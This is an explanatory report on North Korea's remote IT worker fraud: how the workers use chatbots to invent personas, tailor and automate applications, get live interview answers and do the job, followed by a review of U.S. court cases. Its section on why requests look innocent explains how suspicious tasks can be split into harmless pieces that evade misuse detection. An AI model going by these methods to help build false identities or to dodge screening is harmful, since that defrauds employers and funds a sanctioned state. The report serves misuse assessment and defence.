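# North Korea's AI-assisted remote IT worker fraud, and what it shows about choosing misuse scenarios

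## What is the North Korean IT worker scheme, and how did it run before chatbots?

In the IT worker scheme, North Korea places programmers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities and takes most of what they earn. The employer believes it has hired a developer in, say, Arizona or Kyiv, but the worker is in China, Russia or North Korea. The scheme has run since at least the mid-2010s. Volz reported in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the FBI broke up more than 40 sites in Texas that kept such workers connected in September 2026, and that the scheme's full size is unclear but probably vast.

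Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported that people who appear to belong to the scheme use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to get the jobs and to do them. How much the models changed the scheme depends on what the workers could already do without them. The best public record of that is the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), an advisory published on 16 May, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fullest later account is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven states that tracks breaches of UN sanctions. It covers January 2024 to September 2025, so some of the methods it describes may already involve chatbots.

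### Who the workers are, and who takes their pay

Estimates of the number of IT workers differ widely. A UN panel estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were overseas in 2023. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which calls its figures conservative, estimated that 1,000 to 2,000 were outside North Korea in early 2025. Of these, 1,000 to 1,500 were in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos, a few in each of four African countries and an unknown number in Cambodia. The team estimated that another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea, where Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have helped improve the internet service.

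Most of the workers answer to the agencies that build the country's weapons. According to the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI, the largest share comes from the 313 General Bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which controls nuclear weapon and ballistic missile research and production. The Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry and the armed forces also run teams.

A manager heads each team, supplies the accounts and identity papers, and holds the workers to a monthly quota. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts that quota at $10,000 or more per worker, though one manager in Russia set goals as low as $3,500. Half of the income goes to the organisation that sent the worker, and at least 5 to 10 per cent goes to the government. Partners and superiors take further cuts, and the worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent. The American agencies also described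 constant surveillance, excessive hours and, in some cases, forced labour, so some of the people committing the fraud are also victims.

Sanctions have left North Korea short of foreign currency, which is why the state goes to this trouble for salaries. UN measures ban most of the goods it used to export legally, including coal, textiles and seafood. Labour is one of the few things it can still sell, and the Security Council has tried to stop that too. Resolution 2375 forbids member states to issue new work permits to North Koreans without the Council's approval, and Resolution 2397 told them to send home North Koreans already earning income in their territory by 22 December 2019. Programmers who work remotely under false names can still earn foreign salaries because they don't need a work permit from the employer's country.

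IT work also pays far better than manual labour. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* gives the UN panel's 2023 figures for all North Korean labour abroad, which come to roughly $5,000 per worker that year. An IT worker who meets a monthly quota of $10,000 brings in twice that in one month, before anyone takes a cut.

### From freelance contracts to salaried posts

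In its early years, the scheme ran mainly on freelance websites, where clients post programming projects and developers bid for them. The UN panel first described it in 2019, when it found that trading companies under the Munitions Industry Department were stationing programmers abroad to earn foreign currency. Developers from one team, Chonsurim, freelanced for an American software company for eight years, until November 2024. They had worked there for about six years before ChatGPT existed.

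The workers also increasingly took salaried jobs. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, titled after the company's code name for the workers, cites a US government finding that more than 300 American companies unknowingly employed them between 2020 and 2022. In a separate post, Microsoft links the opportunity to the pandemic, which sped up online hiring and made employers rely more on remote identity checks.

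### One job from start to finish

To get a full-time developer job at an American company, a worker first needs a persona, meaning an identity with a work history and online profiles. The team steals or rents a real person's details, or invents someone, and gets forged papers to match. In 2022 the workers either made the papers themselves with image-editing software or paid a forger. The workers then fill in professional profiles, put up a portfolio website and apply, often through a staffing agency, which Microsoft considers the easiest way in.

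Before chatbots, the workers preferred text chat and avoided video calls where they could. For job interviews they could not avoid, they trained with scripts, which included a reason for working remotely, or had somebody else appear. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) shows how far a team can divide this work. McKenzie, an independent researcher, gained entry to one team's chat workspaces under a pretext and followed a recruit with no technical skills. The team had chosen the recruit as a "caller" for her spoken English and left the programming to others. That was in 2026, but the American agencies had already noted in 2022 that teams often include members proficient in English or Chinese.

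Once the company has made an offer and checked the documents, it ships a laptop, which goes to a facilitator, a person outside North Korea who lends an identity, hosts computers or moves money for the scheme. The facilitator connects the laptop at home and sets it up so that the worker can control it from abroad while the employer sees an American internet connection. A home or office with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

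Once hired, the workers mostly do the job. Microsoft reports that some employers have counted them among their most talented staff. The workers find excuses to stay off camera, pay accomplices to attend meetings in person, and often hold several jobs at once under different names. Some pass tasks on to programmers of other nationalities, who usually do not know who they are working for. Employers pay the salary into an account that the facilitator has opened or lent. The money then moves through payment companies, other people's accounts or cryptocurrency, very often to China, the scheme's main hub for moving money.

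The steps make quite different demands:

| Step | Technical skill | Fluent English | Person in the hiring country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and papers | Some, or money for a forger | Little | Sometimes, to lend an identity |
| Profiles and application | Enough for credible work samples | Yes, written | No |
| Interview | Yes | Yes, spoken | Sometimes, as a stand-in |
| Identity checks | Little | Little | Often |
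| Laptop delivery | No | No | Yes |
| Remote login | Some | No | Yes |
| Daily work | Yes | Yes, mostly written | Only for appearances in person |
| Salary | No | Little | Usually, for a bank account |
| Transfer abroad | Some | Little | Sometimes; brokers elsewhere do much of it |

The workers have found it hardest to do without what the last column lists. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI with the Texas raids, calls the obstacles physical, financial and legal (quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries*, 2026). Somebody has to receive the hardware, get past location-based fraud controls, and pass the identity checks required for legitimate employment. Facilitators have lately taken on more of the work. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (13 October 2026) describes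 Americans who take money to sit in interviews, appear on camera and complete drug tests for the worker.

Freelance contracts need less of this. Freelancers normally supply their own computers, so the team only needs someone else's account on the platform, and the account's owner can live in a third country. The Chonsurim team in Laos, for example, relied on Ukrainians who lent credentials and hosted computers.

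### Training, and the advisory of May 2022

North Korea picks future programmers young. Pupils from selected secondary schools compete for places at a few elite universities, and about 30,000 students at the top three were studying information and communications technology when the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI wrote their advisory. Graduates received further training at regional research centres at home and abroad, in East Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Teams also had to spend time teaching newcomers English as well as programming. In Laos, Chonsurim rotated its staff so that experienced workers could coach newcomers in both before leaving.

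The advisory addressed companies that hire freelancers and the platforms that connect them. It warned that anyone who employed or paid the workers risked legal penalties, and it listed warning signs: logins to one account from several countries in a short time, very simple portfolio sites, missed deadlines, a developer who could not be reached during working hours, and a request to ship a laptop to an address that did not match the identity papers. Its recommendations included video interviews and direct calls to former employers and universities.

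The warning signs include repeated use of the same document templates for bids and project messages across different accounts. Templates are a crude way to produce passable business English in bulk, and teams may have relied on them to handle the volume of writing before they had chatbots. Poor English is not on the list, perhaps because the workers wrote well enough or because clients on freelance sites expect imperfect English.

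### Wages, theft and extortion

The scheme does three kinds of harm. Its main purpose is to earn wages for a sanctioned state, and this is the harm an employer is least likely to notice, because a company that receives working software for its money may never suspect anything.

Some of the workers have also stolen from their employers. In 2022 the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI described developers who took more than $50,000 from an American employer in 30 small instalments. The agencies thought IT workers were unlikely to take part in hacking themselves, though some had used their access to help North Korean hackers. Later thefts have involved much larger sums. In March 2024, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole cryptocurrency worth about $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game where they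 worked. They returned it the next day, probably in part because they could not launder it.

*Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), from the North Korea specialist publication 38 North, takes that failure as a sign that the thieves were programmers without the skills of the state's hacking units. It criticises the monitoring team for treating the scheme as a branch of North Korean hacking when its finances and organisation differ. The criticism seems right for most of the workers' daily work, which doesn't involve attacking anyone's systems. But the Munchables theft shows that the two activities can overlap, because the access workers need for their jobs can also be used to steal.

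Extortion usually comes after dismissal. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, told the monitoring team that attempts had increased since late October 2024. Recently fired workers were threatening to publish a former employer's data and source code or give them to a competitor. Before that, a dismissed worker would more often recommend another of his own personas for the vacancy. Mandiant suggests this may be because the workers now suspect that the employer has found them out, and so have no hope of being rehired. Help Net Security reports that the FBI has also recorded death threats against former managers and their families.

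### Contagious Interview

A second North Korean operation, Contagious Interview, is easy to confuse with the IT worker scheme because it also involves fake identities and job interviews. Hackers pose as an employer, invite software developers to an online interview, and ask them to install a package for review. The package contains malicious code that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The victims are job-seekers, while the IT worker scheme targets companies that pay salaries. The security company Palo Alto Networks identified the campaign in November 2023 and named the reverse case, in which North Koreans pose as applicants, Wagemole. The two operations may share some people. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team names one IT worker in Russia who may have links to both, but lists the affiliation of Contagious Interview as unconfirmed.

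### Four terms from the assessment of AI models

Companies that build language models try to anticipate misuse. They start from a *threat model*, a description of who might misuse a system, how, and what harm would result. For example, a lone extremist with some training in chemistry might use a chatbot to make a nerve agent and release it in a crowd.

A *scenario* is narrower than a threat model. It is one specific course of misuse that an assessor chooses to examine. A threat model about hiring fraud could lead to dozens of scenarios. In one, an applicant with weak English pastes a recruiter's written questions into a chatbot and sends back its answers.

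A *pre-release assessment* is the testing and risk analysis a developer does before making a model available. For example, the developer might give the model a hundred known software flaws and count how many it can exploit. If the result reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance, the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. After release, the developer can still check how people use the model for signs of misuse, which is called account monitoring.

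*Counterfactual uplift* is what an actor achieves with a model beyond what they would achieve with the other tools available. Suppose a worker sends out 40 job applications a week with a chatbot, and could send 30 with templates and help from a colleague who writes good English. The uplift is 10 applications a week, even though the worker used the chatbot for all 40. How much the North Korean teams could achieve without chatbots is hard to establish, but it was well above zero, because they had gotten jobs at hundreds of American companies before ChatGPT came out.

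## What do the workers use language models for?

The workers use language models at every stage of the scheme, from inventing an applicant to replying to colleagues once that applicant has a job. Most of their requests are for ordinary office and programming help. Some of the evidence comes from the companies that run the models, which can read what a user typed but often can't tell who the user is. Most of the rest comes from investigators who have watched suspected workers' screens or obtained their files. These investigators know much better who they are dealing with, but they have seen only a few small teams.

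OpenAI published two case studies in 2025, both with the main title *Deceptive Employment Scheme*. The first came out in February, after the company had banned dozens of accounts whose behavior matched what Microsoft and Google had already attributed to the IT worker scheme. The second followed in June. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities in either case, so it treats the link to North Korea as suspected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more confident and attributed "a large number of accounts" to North Korean operatives in a case study in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August.

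### Inventing the applicant

A persona needs a name, a home town, an education, a career and a face. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that workers have asked AI systems for lists of names that suit a given nationality, and for matching email address formats. Anthropic saw users work out the rest of the biography with Claude, including a professional background, past projects, a coherent career story, and cultural references to make the person seem authentic.

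Anthropic illustrates this with sample prompts. In one, the user asks which country a certain name comes from, then asks for an example home location near Sydney and an example Australian phone number. In another, the user checks whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science and asks for a summary of a past job in simple English, without "AI terms and verbs". Anthropic labels these prompts "simulated", so they presumably resemble real ones without reproducing them. Microsoft likewise presents "Create a list of 100 Greek names" only as the type of prompt a worker might use. The samples give a fair idea of the help the workers wanted, but the spelling mistakes in Anthropic's versions are poor evidence of how well the workers write English.

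The workers also invent people to vouch for the applicant. In February 2025 OpenAI found separate material for "support" personas, who gave references and recommended the applicant for jobs. An employer who contacts the referee named on a résumé may therefore be writing to the applicant's own team.

Altering photographs requires image tools, which are a different technology from language models, though some chatbots now include them. In October 2024 Microsoft found a public online repository containing photographs, résumés and account details of suspected workers. The suspects appeared to have used AI software to put their own faces on stolen identity documents and to make snapshots look as if they were taken in more professional settings, such as an office. Two résumés for different people used versions of the same photograph.

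In 2026, the security researchers Mauro Eldritch and Heiner García set up a fake cryptocurrency company and hired three suspected North Korean IT workers. According to their report, *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (2026), one new hire sent them a forged driving licence whose file data showed that Google's Gemini had processed the image. Another sent what appeared to be a genuine photograph of somebody else's licence.

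The workers' personas vary in quality. IBM X-Force and the security company Flare found that workers look up local companies and universities to make a résumé credible, but that their public code portfolios often held little, or only staged material with no real activity behind it (Help Net Security, *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks*, 2026). Large employers seem to find the work histories more convincing than they used to. Amazon's count of attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get hired roughly doubled in a year, and its security executive CJ Moses said that applicants use AI to make false work histories harder to spot (DiMolfetta, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, 2026).

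### Applying for jobs

A résumé does better if it repeats the skills named in the advertisement, so workers use language models to tailor their applications. Microsoft describes workers giving a model a job posting and asking it to pick out and summarise the requirements. The workers then adjust the persona to match. In February 2025, OpenAI saw workers use models for the same tailoring, and for cover letters and online job profiles. By June 2025, Microsoft had noticed that the workers' résumés looked more polished and no longer contained grammatical errors, which it put down to AI.

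At first, people typed these requests one at a time. By June 2025, OpenAI reported, some users were trying to automate them. They had the model repeatedly turn a job description, a skills template and a persona's profile into a finished résumé. They also asked how to build software to track the applications.

The June case also suggested a division of labour. OpenAI thought it was probably looking at core operators, who ran the automation, and contractors, who carried out application tasks for them. Some of the contractors may have been in Africa, posing as applicants, and others may have operated hardware in the United States. The suspected contractors used ChatGPT to complete their share of the applications and to write what looked like messages to the core operators, asking about their pay and the personas they were applying under.

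Eldritch and García had seen the tools for this stage about a year before their fake company made the news. *Smile, You're on Camera* (December 2025) describes an earlier operation in which García posed as an American developer willing to lend his identity and his laptop. The laptops were really virtual machines supplied by ANY.RUN, which sells software for observing malicious programs, and the researchers could watch everything that happened on them. A recruiter who called himself Blaze signed in to his Google account and switched on synchronisation, which copied his browser extensions to the machine. One extension filled in application forms, another automated the job search, and a third stored prompts for reuse. The researchers could see the extensions but not the prompts he had used, and they kept crashing the machines before he could do any real work.

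Teams also store the results for reuse. The security company Group-IB found repositories containing identity kits, application templates, AI-generated answers and login details, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (*개발자 지원합니다*, 2026). Group-IB traced the activity back to at least 2021, so some of these teams worked without chatbots at first.

The number of applications a team sends varies widely. Nisos (2026), a security company, investigated a group of up to 22 operatives after one of them applied for a job there. It counted at least 166,893 applications, more than 21,645 interviews and at least 76 job offers, or about 2,200 applications for each offer. If the applications fell in the same ten months as the offers, each operative sent an average of roughly 25 a day. A smaller team that The Wall Street Journal followed approached just over 1,000 companies in a little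 more than three months. The difference is large, though the second figure counts companies rather than applications, and Nisos sells protection against this kind of fraud. Nisos reports that the group used AI tools but does not state how many of the applications the tools helped write.

### Getting through the interview

Workers use models to prepare for job interviews and to get help during them. Anthropic saw workers use models for mock interviews and coaching beforehand, and for real-time help during coding tests. The users in OpenAI's February case appeared to generate answers to technical questions and to questions about their behaviour at work. By June, users were also getting answers based on résumés they had uploaded, which would help a worker with several personas avoid mixing up their invented careers.

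OpenAI did not see the February users try its speech-to-speech tools, which would have let them talk with the model directly. But a leaked recording shows that a text chatbot can still help somebody who has to speak. Wall Street Journal reporters spent a year studying a small team through data hacked from its computers. The data was in an open online archive and included browser histories, messages and recordings of the workers' screens during interviews. The reporters traced the team to Shenyang, a Chinese city near the North Korean border.

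The Insider's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's documentary, describes one such recording. The applicant opens ChatGPT in advance. A speech recognition program turns the interviewer's question into text, and the applicant copies that text into ChatGPT and reads the answer aloud word for word. No developer's case studies include such direct evidence, because a developer sees the question and the answer but not the person reading the answer aloud. The recording covers a single interview, but the team leader's calendar for one week in January 2025 listed 22 interviews by at least seven people. The reporters counted at least nine jobs that the team obtained in the United States and Britain.

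Commercial software now does much of this copying automatically. One of the extensions in Blaze's browser provides answers to interview questions in real time. Eldritch and García also interviewed a man for their fake company who called himself Jack Anderson. He struggled with English and kept glancing to one side, as if reading from a second screen. They inferred from his behaviour that he was relying on live translation, but they didn't see the tool itself. At a later team meeting he grew visibly nervous as his turn to speak approached, then used a coughing fit to avoid speaking, apparently because the translation had failed.

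A team with a fluent English speaker, such as the "caller" whom McKenzie followed, has less need for any of it.

The workers' use of artificial voice and video is harder to assess. In June 2025, Microsoft reported that workers were experimenting with voice-changing software, but it had not itself seen them combine an artificial voice with artificial video. In a March 2026 post, it listed live voice changing and false video overlays among the methods it had observed, but that list covers several hacking groups. For the IT workers specifically, the post again mentions only voice-changing software, which they used to hide their accents.

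Officials have since made broader claims. Todd Hemmen of the FBI told a conference in July 2026 that the workers use AI to create CVs and identity documents, take part in video interviews and generate convincing deepfakes (IBTimes UK, *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*, 2026). Eleven governments issued an alert the same month about increasingly sophisticated methods, including AI (The Korea Times, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, 2026). Neither article gives a detailed example of someone using a deepfake to pass an interview.

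### Doing the job

Once hired, the workers use models mainly to do the work. Anthropic put numbers on this in August 2025:

| Category | Share of activity | What the users wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Components and interfaces for websites and apps |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts, algorithms, general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews, coaching, practice answers |
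| Backend development | 3% | Server software and connections between programs |

Frontend development means programming what users see and click on, while backend development deals with the servers behind it. Anthropic adds that about 80 per cent of the use was consistent with active employment, meaning it looked like the activity of people who already had jobs rather than people looking for them.

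The figures are less precise than they look because Anthropic gives neither the number of accounts nor the unit behind "percentage of activity", which could be messages, conversations, users or amounts of text. A worker who pastes in a thousand lines of code to have one mistake corrected sends one message but a lot of text, so programming would make up a larger share of the text than of the messages. Without the number of accounts, we also can't tell whether a few heavy users produced most of the activity.

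The categories in Anthropic's table sum to 100 per cent, but none covers the résumés, cover letters and emails to colleagues that the company describes elsewhere in the case study. Anthropic either counted these under other headings or left them out. The three programming categories add up to 90 per cent, ten points more than the share consistent with active employment. If both figures are percentages of the same total, some of the programming must have served another purpose, perhaps coding tests or portfolio samples.

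Citing public reporting, Anthropic also writes that the workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue. It doesn't name any employer that it identified from the accounts. Its conclusion that the users can hardly program or write professionally without Claude goes well beyond what the usage figures can show.

The sample prompts for this stage, which are also simulated, include both difficult and very basic questions. One user asks how to run Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, on a cluster of computers. Others ask how to use Outlook, how to check whether a programming language is installed, and what a colleague meant by "we had our first picnic of the season".

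The other developers describe similar help. After apparently finding jobs, the users in OpenAI's February case used ChatGPT to write code, fix faults and message coworkers. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, logged in from unauthorized countries or worked odd hours. In the June case, users wanted small programs to move the mouse or keep a computer awake, possibly to make an unattended laptop look in use.

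According to Microsoft, the workers also use AI to translate messages and documents, write professional replies, and answer technical questions in areas they don't know. Microsoft has seen groups use it to keep the same tone across emails, chats and documents, which would be useful when several people write under one name or one worker writes as several people. Translation is not new to them. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT found frequent use of Google Translate with Korean in leaked data from a worker's device, as CryptoSlate reported in *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities*.

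The most detailed view of a working day comes from the fake company, where Eldritch and García posed as managers and gave each of the three developers a virtual desktop from ANY.RUN. The developers were supposed to build a cryptocurrency service, with one working on the website and two on the parts behind it. They relied heavily on ChatGPT for writing and coding. When they couldn't get the free test currency they needed, one of them complained to ChatGPT that "all of them require real money now". They used it to work through a faulty software installation, moving its answers back and forth between two code editors. They also asked it simple questions about their assignments that they could have asked their managers. The researchers thought the resulting website looked like generic AI output.

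The operation is useful evidence because the developers didn't know anybody was watching, but it has weaknesses. The researchers observed only three people, all recruited from one recruiter's circle. The researchers also disrupted the network on purpose, so some of the problems that the developers took to ChatGPT were ones a normal employer wouldn't have caused. ANY.RUN hosted the desktops and published the results alongside advertisements for its own product. Still, the screens showed the same mix of coding and routine questions that Anthropic and OpenAI, as model providers, had reported a year earlier.

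In all these cases a person typed a request, read the answer and decided what to do with it. An agentic system instead pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and checking results without a new instruction each time. As of March 2026, Microsoft had not seen hackers and fraudsters use such systems on a large scale, which it attributed to their unreliability and the risks of running them. It described one exception, a related North Korean group called Coral Sleet, which used agentic tools to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malicious software. The developers at the fake company may already have used AI this way for programming. They also used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI can change many files on its own, though the researchers don't record whether they let it.

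### Recruiting helpers

Workers have also used models to look for facilitators. In February 2025 OpenAI found users writing social media posts to find people who would receive and host laptops at home, or lend their identities so that an applicant could pass a background check. At least one of the posts appeared on a social network, and it seemed to be aimed at Americans who would not realise they were joining a fraud.

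By June, the core operators in OpenAI's second case were generating what resembled job advertisements for contractors in different parts of the world, and text about recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops. They also asked for technical help, including how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country and how to avoid its security software.

Some recruiters write their pitches without a language model. Microsoft reproduces an advertisement that offers facilitators a partnership with a remote job candidate in a competitive market, but does not claim that AI wrote it. A person almost certainly wrote the message that led Eldritch and García to Blaze. It contained the line "Really appreacited at your good skills", which a chatbot would have corrected, and accounts had posted it to dozens of developers. Blaze's browser was full of AI tools, so the teams evidently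 use them unevenly, even where poor English might put a recruit off.

### Why most requests look like any developer's

Microsoft gives "help me respond to this email" as an example of a prompt the workers use in their daily work, and points out that many employees use AI in exactly this way. Suppose a manager in Chicago emails two developers on a team to ask why a payment page is late. One is a Brazilian who works under her own name and worries about her English. The other is a North Korean in Shenyang who the company thinks is a man from Ohio. Each pastes the manager's email into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply that explains the delay and promises the page by Thursday.

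The chatbot gives both of them similar, good replies, and the manager learns the same thing from either one. The second case is fraud because the developer has lied about who he is and most of his pay goes to a sanctioned state, but neither fact appears in the email or the request. According to Microsoft, the difference is the intent behind the prompt, which in the second case is to make the recipient believe in a false identity.

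Programming requests, which made up 90 per cent of the activity in Anthropic's table, give even less sign of fraud. A button that doesn't respond on a phone needs the same fix whoever is paying for the website. The workers don't have to trick a model into helping with this kind of work, because no sensible rule would forbid it.

Requests from other stages differ in how much they give away:

| Request | Who else might make it | Suspicious by itself? |
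|---|---|---|
| A list of Greek names | A novelist, or a programmer filling a test database | No |
| A résumé that fits a job advertisement | Almost any job-seeker | No |
| An answer to an interview question | A candidate who is practising | Only if the interview is under way |
| A correction to some website code | Any frontend developer | No |
| A reply to a manager's email | Any employee | No |
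| A program that keeps a computer awake | Someone running a long calculation | Hardly |
| An excuse for logging in from a forbidden country | An employee who travelled without permission | Somewhat |
| A reference from an invented former manager | A dishonest applicant of any nationality | Yes, if the user admits the manager is invented |
| A post seeking people to host company laptops for someone else | Few honest users | Yes |

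Even the more suspicious tasks can often be split into harmless pieces. In the simulated exchange about Sydney, the user asks where a name comes from, where a person might live and what a local phone number looks like, without ever asking for a false Australian identity. A tourist or a student might ask any of those questions. Similarly, a user can ask for a reference letter praising a developer without mentioning that the manager signing it doesn't exist, and real managers ask for such letters all the time.

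When one account writes résumés for five people with different names and nationalities, and then writes references from their former managers, the requests together are much harder to explain innocently than any one of them alone. A résumé-writing service might make some of the same requests, though.

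## What do the court cases show?

American court cases document the stolen identities, laptop farms and movement of money in more detail than any AI company could. But the US Justice Department's announcements of the main cases never describe a worker using a chatbot.

Courts have sentenced only facilitators in these cases, nearly all of them living in the United States. Prosecutors have also charged North Koreans, who are abroad and may never stand trial. A guilty plea establishes that the defendant committed the crime, but an indictment contains only what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the law presumes the defendants innocent.

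### The first cases

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. The authorities arrested her in May 2024, and in February 2025 she pleaded guilty to conspiracies to commit wire fraud and launder money, and to aggravated identity theft. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The fullest official summary is *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) from the IRS, the American tax agency, which investigated the case with the FBI. Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The scheme used 68 stolen identities. Fortune (2025) puts the workers' pay at $17.1 million. Microsoft's figure of more than 300 American employers may come from this case.

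When investigators searched the house in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops, with notes recording the company and identity each belonged to. Chapman had sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The workers collected job postings from companies they wanted to join. They also applied for jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success.

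The largest sum appears in a December 2024 indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*. Prosecutors in St. Louis allege that 14 North Koreans worked for two companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia, and generated at least $88 million in about six years. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, the conspiracy ended in March 2023. The two companies employed at least 130 programmers, whom they called "IT Warriors", and held "socialism competitions" with prizes for those who brought in the most money.

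The same defendants allegedly built websites for invented contracting firms, to make their personas look experienced. One site contained the words "Nor, moreover, is there anyone who loves pain because it is pain", an English version of the Latin text that web designers use as a placeholder. Somebody had apparently translated it and left it in. Some of the workers also stole source code and threatened to publish it. One employer that refused to pay suffered hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage.

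In January 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two North Koreans, a Mexican and two Americans (Justice Department, *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted*). The group allegedly obtained work from at least 64 American companies between April 2018 and August 2024. Ten of those companies paid at least $866,255, most of which the defendants allegedly laundered through a Chinese bank account.

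One of the five, Erick Ntekereze Prince, has since pleaded guilty. His company, Taggcar, supplied "certified" IT workers to clients, although he knew the workers were abroad and using false identities. In May 2026, the Justice Department reported his 18-month sentence in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. At that time, the other American was awaiting trial, the Mexican was in Dutch custody awaiting extradition, and the two North Koreans were fugitives.

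Matthew Isaac Knoot of Nashville received the same sentence in a separate case. Four companies had shipped laptops to his homes, believing they had hired "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. The companies paid more than $250,000 in wages over about 13 months, then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. The clean-up also cost more than the wages in Prince's case.

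### The nationwide action of June 2025

*Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* combines the results of several investigations. It reports searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. These totals include not only the FBI's June actions but also eight searches and the seizure of four websites and more than 70 computers and other devices in October 2024.

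The department also announced charges in Massachusetts against Zhenxing Wang, an American, and six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals. Another American, Kejia Wang, agreed to plead guilty. The two Wangs, both from New Jersey, later admitted their part in a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. It used the identities of more than 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 companies and generated more than $5 million. In April 2026 a judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months. The other eight defendants remained at large.

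Kejia Wang managed the scheme in the United States. In 2023 he travelled to China twice to meet people involved in it, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. According to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he supervised at least five facilitators, who kept hundreds of company computers at their homes. The Wangs set up shell companies with bank accounts to receive the pay, and the American facilitators together earned nearly $700,000. In early 2024, someone working with them from abroad opened a California defence contractor's files, which contained export-controlled military technical data.

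A second indictment from the nationwide action concerns theft. Prosecutors in Georgia allege that four North Koreans travelled to the United Arab Emirates on North Korean documents and worked there as a team. Two of them got jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and a virtual token company in Serbia, and one of these two persuaded the Serbian company to hire another member of the team. In early 2022 the first two allegedly used their access to steal cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000.

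### From guilty pleas to the Texas raids

Five more defendants, including Prince, pleaded guilty in November 2025, according to the US Justice Department announcement *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*. Three of them were Americans who lent their identities and hosted laptops from 2019 to 2022. Two of the three also took drug tests for the workers. One of the three, who was serving in the US Army at the time, earned at least $51,397, while the other two received less than $5,000 each.

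The fifth was Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 companies. CyberScoop reports that he managed up to 871 identities and once sent a computer to Chapman's laptop farm. A court later sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced two further actions, one in Ohio and one in Texas. The Ohio indictment charges 14 people: two Americans, ten Chinese nationals, and two whose names are under seal. Authorities have arrested the two Americans. Prosecutors allege that the scheme ran from 2019 to about July 2025, affected more than 70 companies and generated about $3 million.

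In Texas, the FBI searched more than 40 homes between 21 and 25 September and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. The Justice Department did not say whether it had arrested or charged anyone there, according to *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. Some coverage, including the National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026), combines these searches with the separate Ohio case against 14 defendants.

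### What the average company paid

Dividing the money by the number of companies gives a rough idea of how much work each employer paid for. The periods and amounts in the table are the authorities' figures, some of which no court has tested.

| Case | Period | Companies | Pay | Average per company | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | Until October 2023 | 309 | $17.1 million | $55,000 | Convicted |
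| Knoot, Tennessee | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $63,000 | Convicted |
| Florida, ten paying companies | April 2018 to August 2024 | 10 | At least $866,255 | $87,000 | One convicted, four charged |
| Florida, all companies | Same | Over 64 | Over $943,069 | $15,000 | Same |
| The Wangs, Massachusetts | About 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | $50,000 | Two convicted, eight charged |
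| Ohio | 2019 to about July 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | $43,000 | Fourteen charged |

At a developer's salary of $100,000 a year, the averages of $87,000, $50,000 and $43,000 would pay for about ten, six and five months of work. At $60,000 a year, they would pay for about 17, ten and nine months. Salaries probably varied widely, and a company may have hired more than one worker or only paid for a small freelance project. The averages therefore suggest that a typical company did not employ a full-time developer for several years, but they can't show how long any one job lasted.

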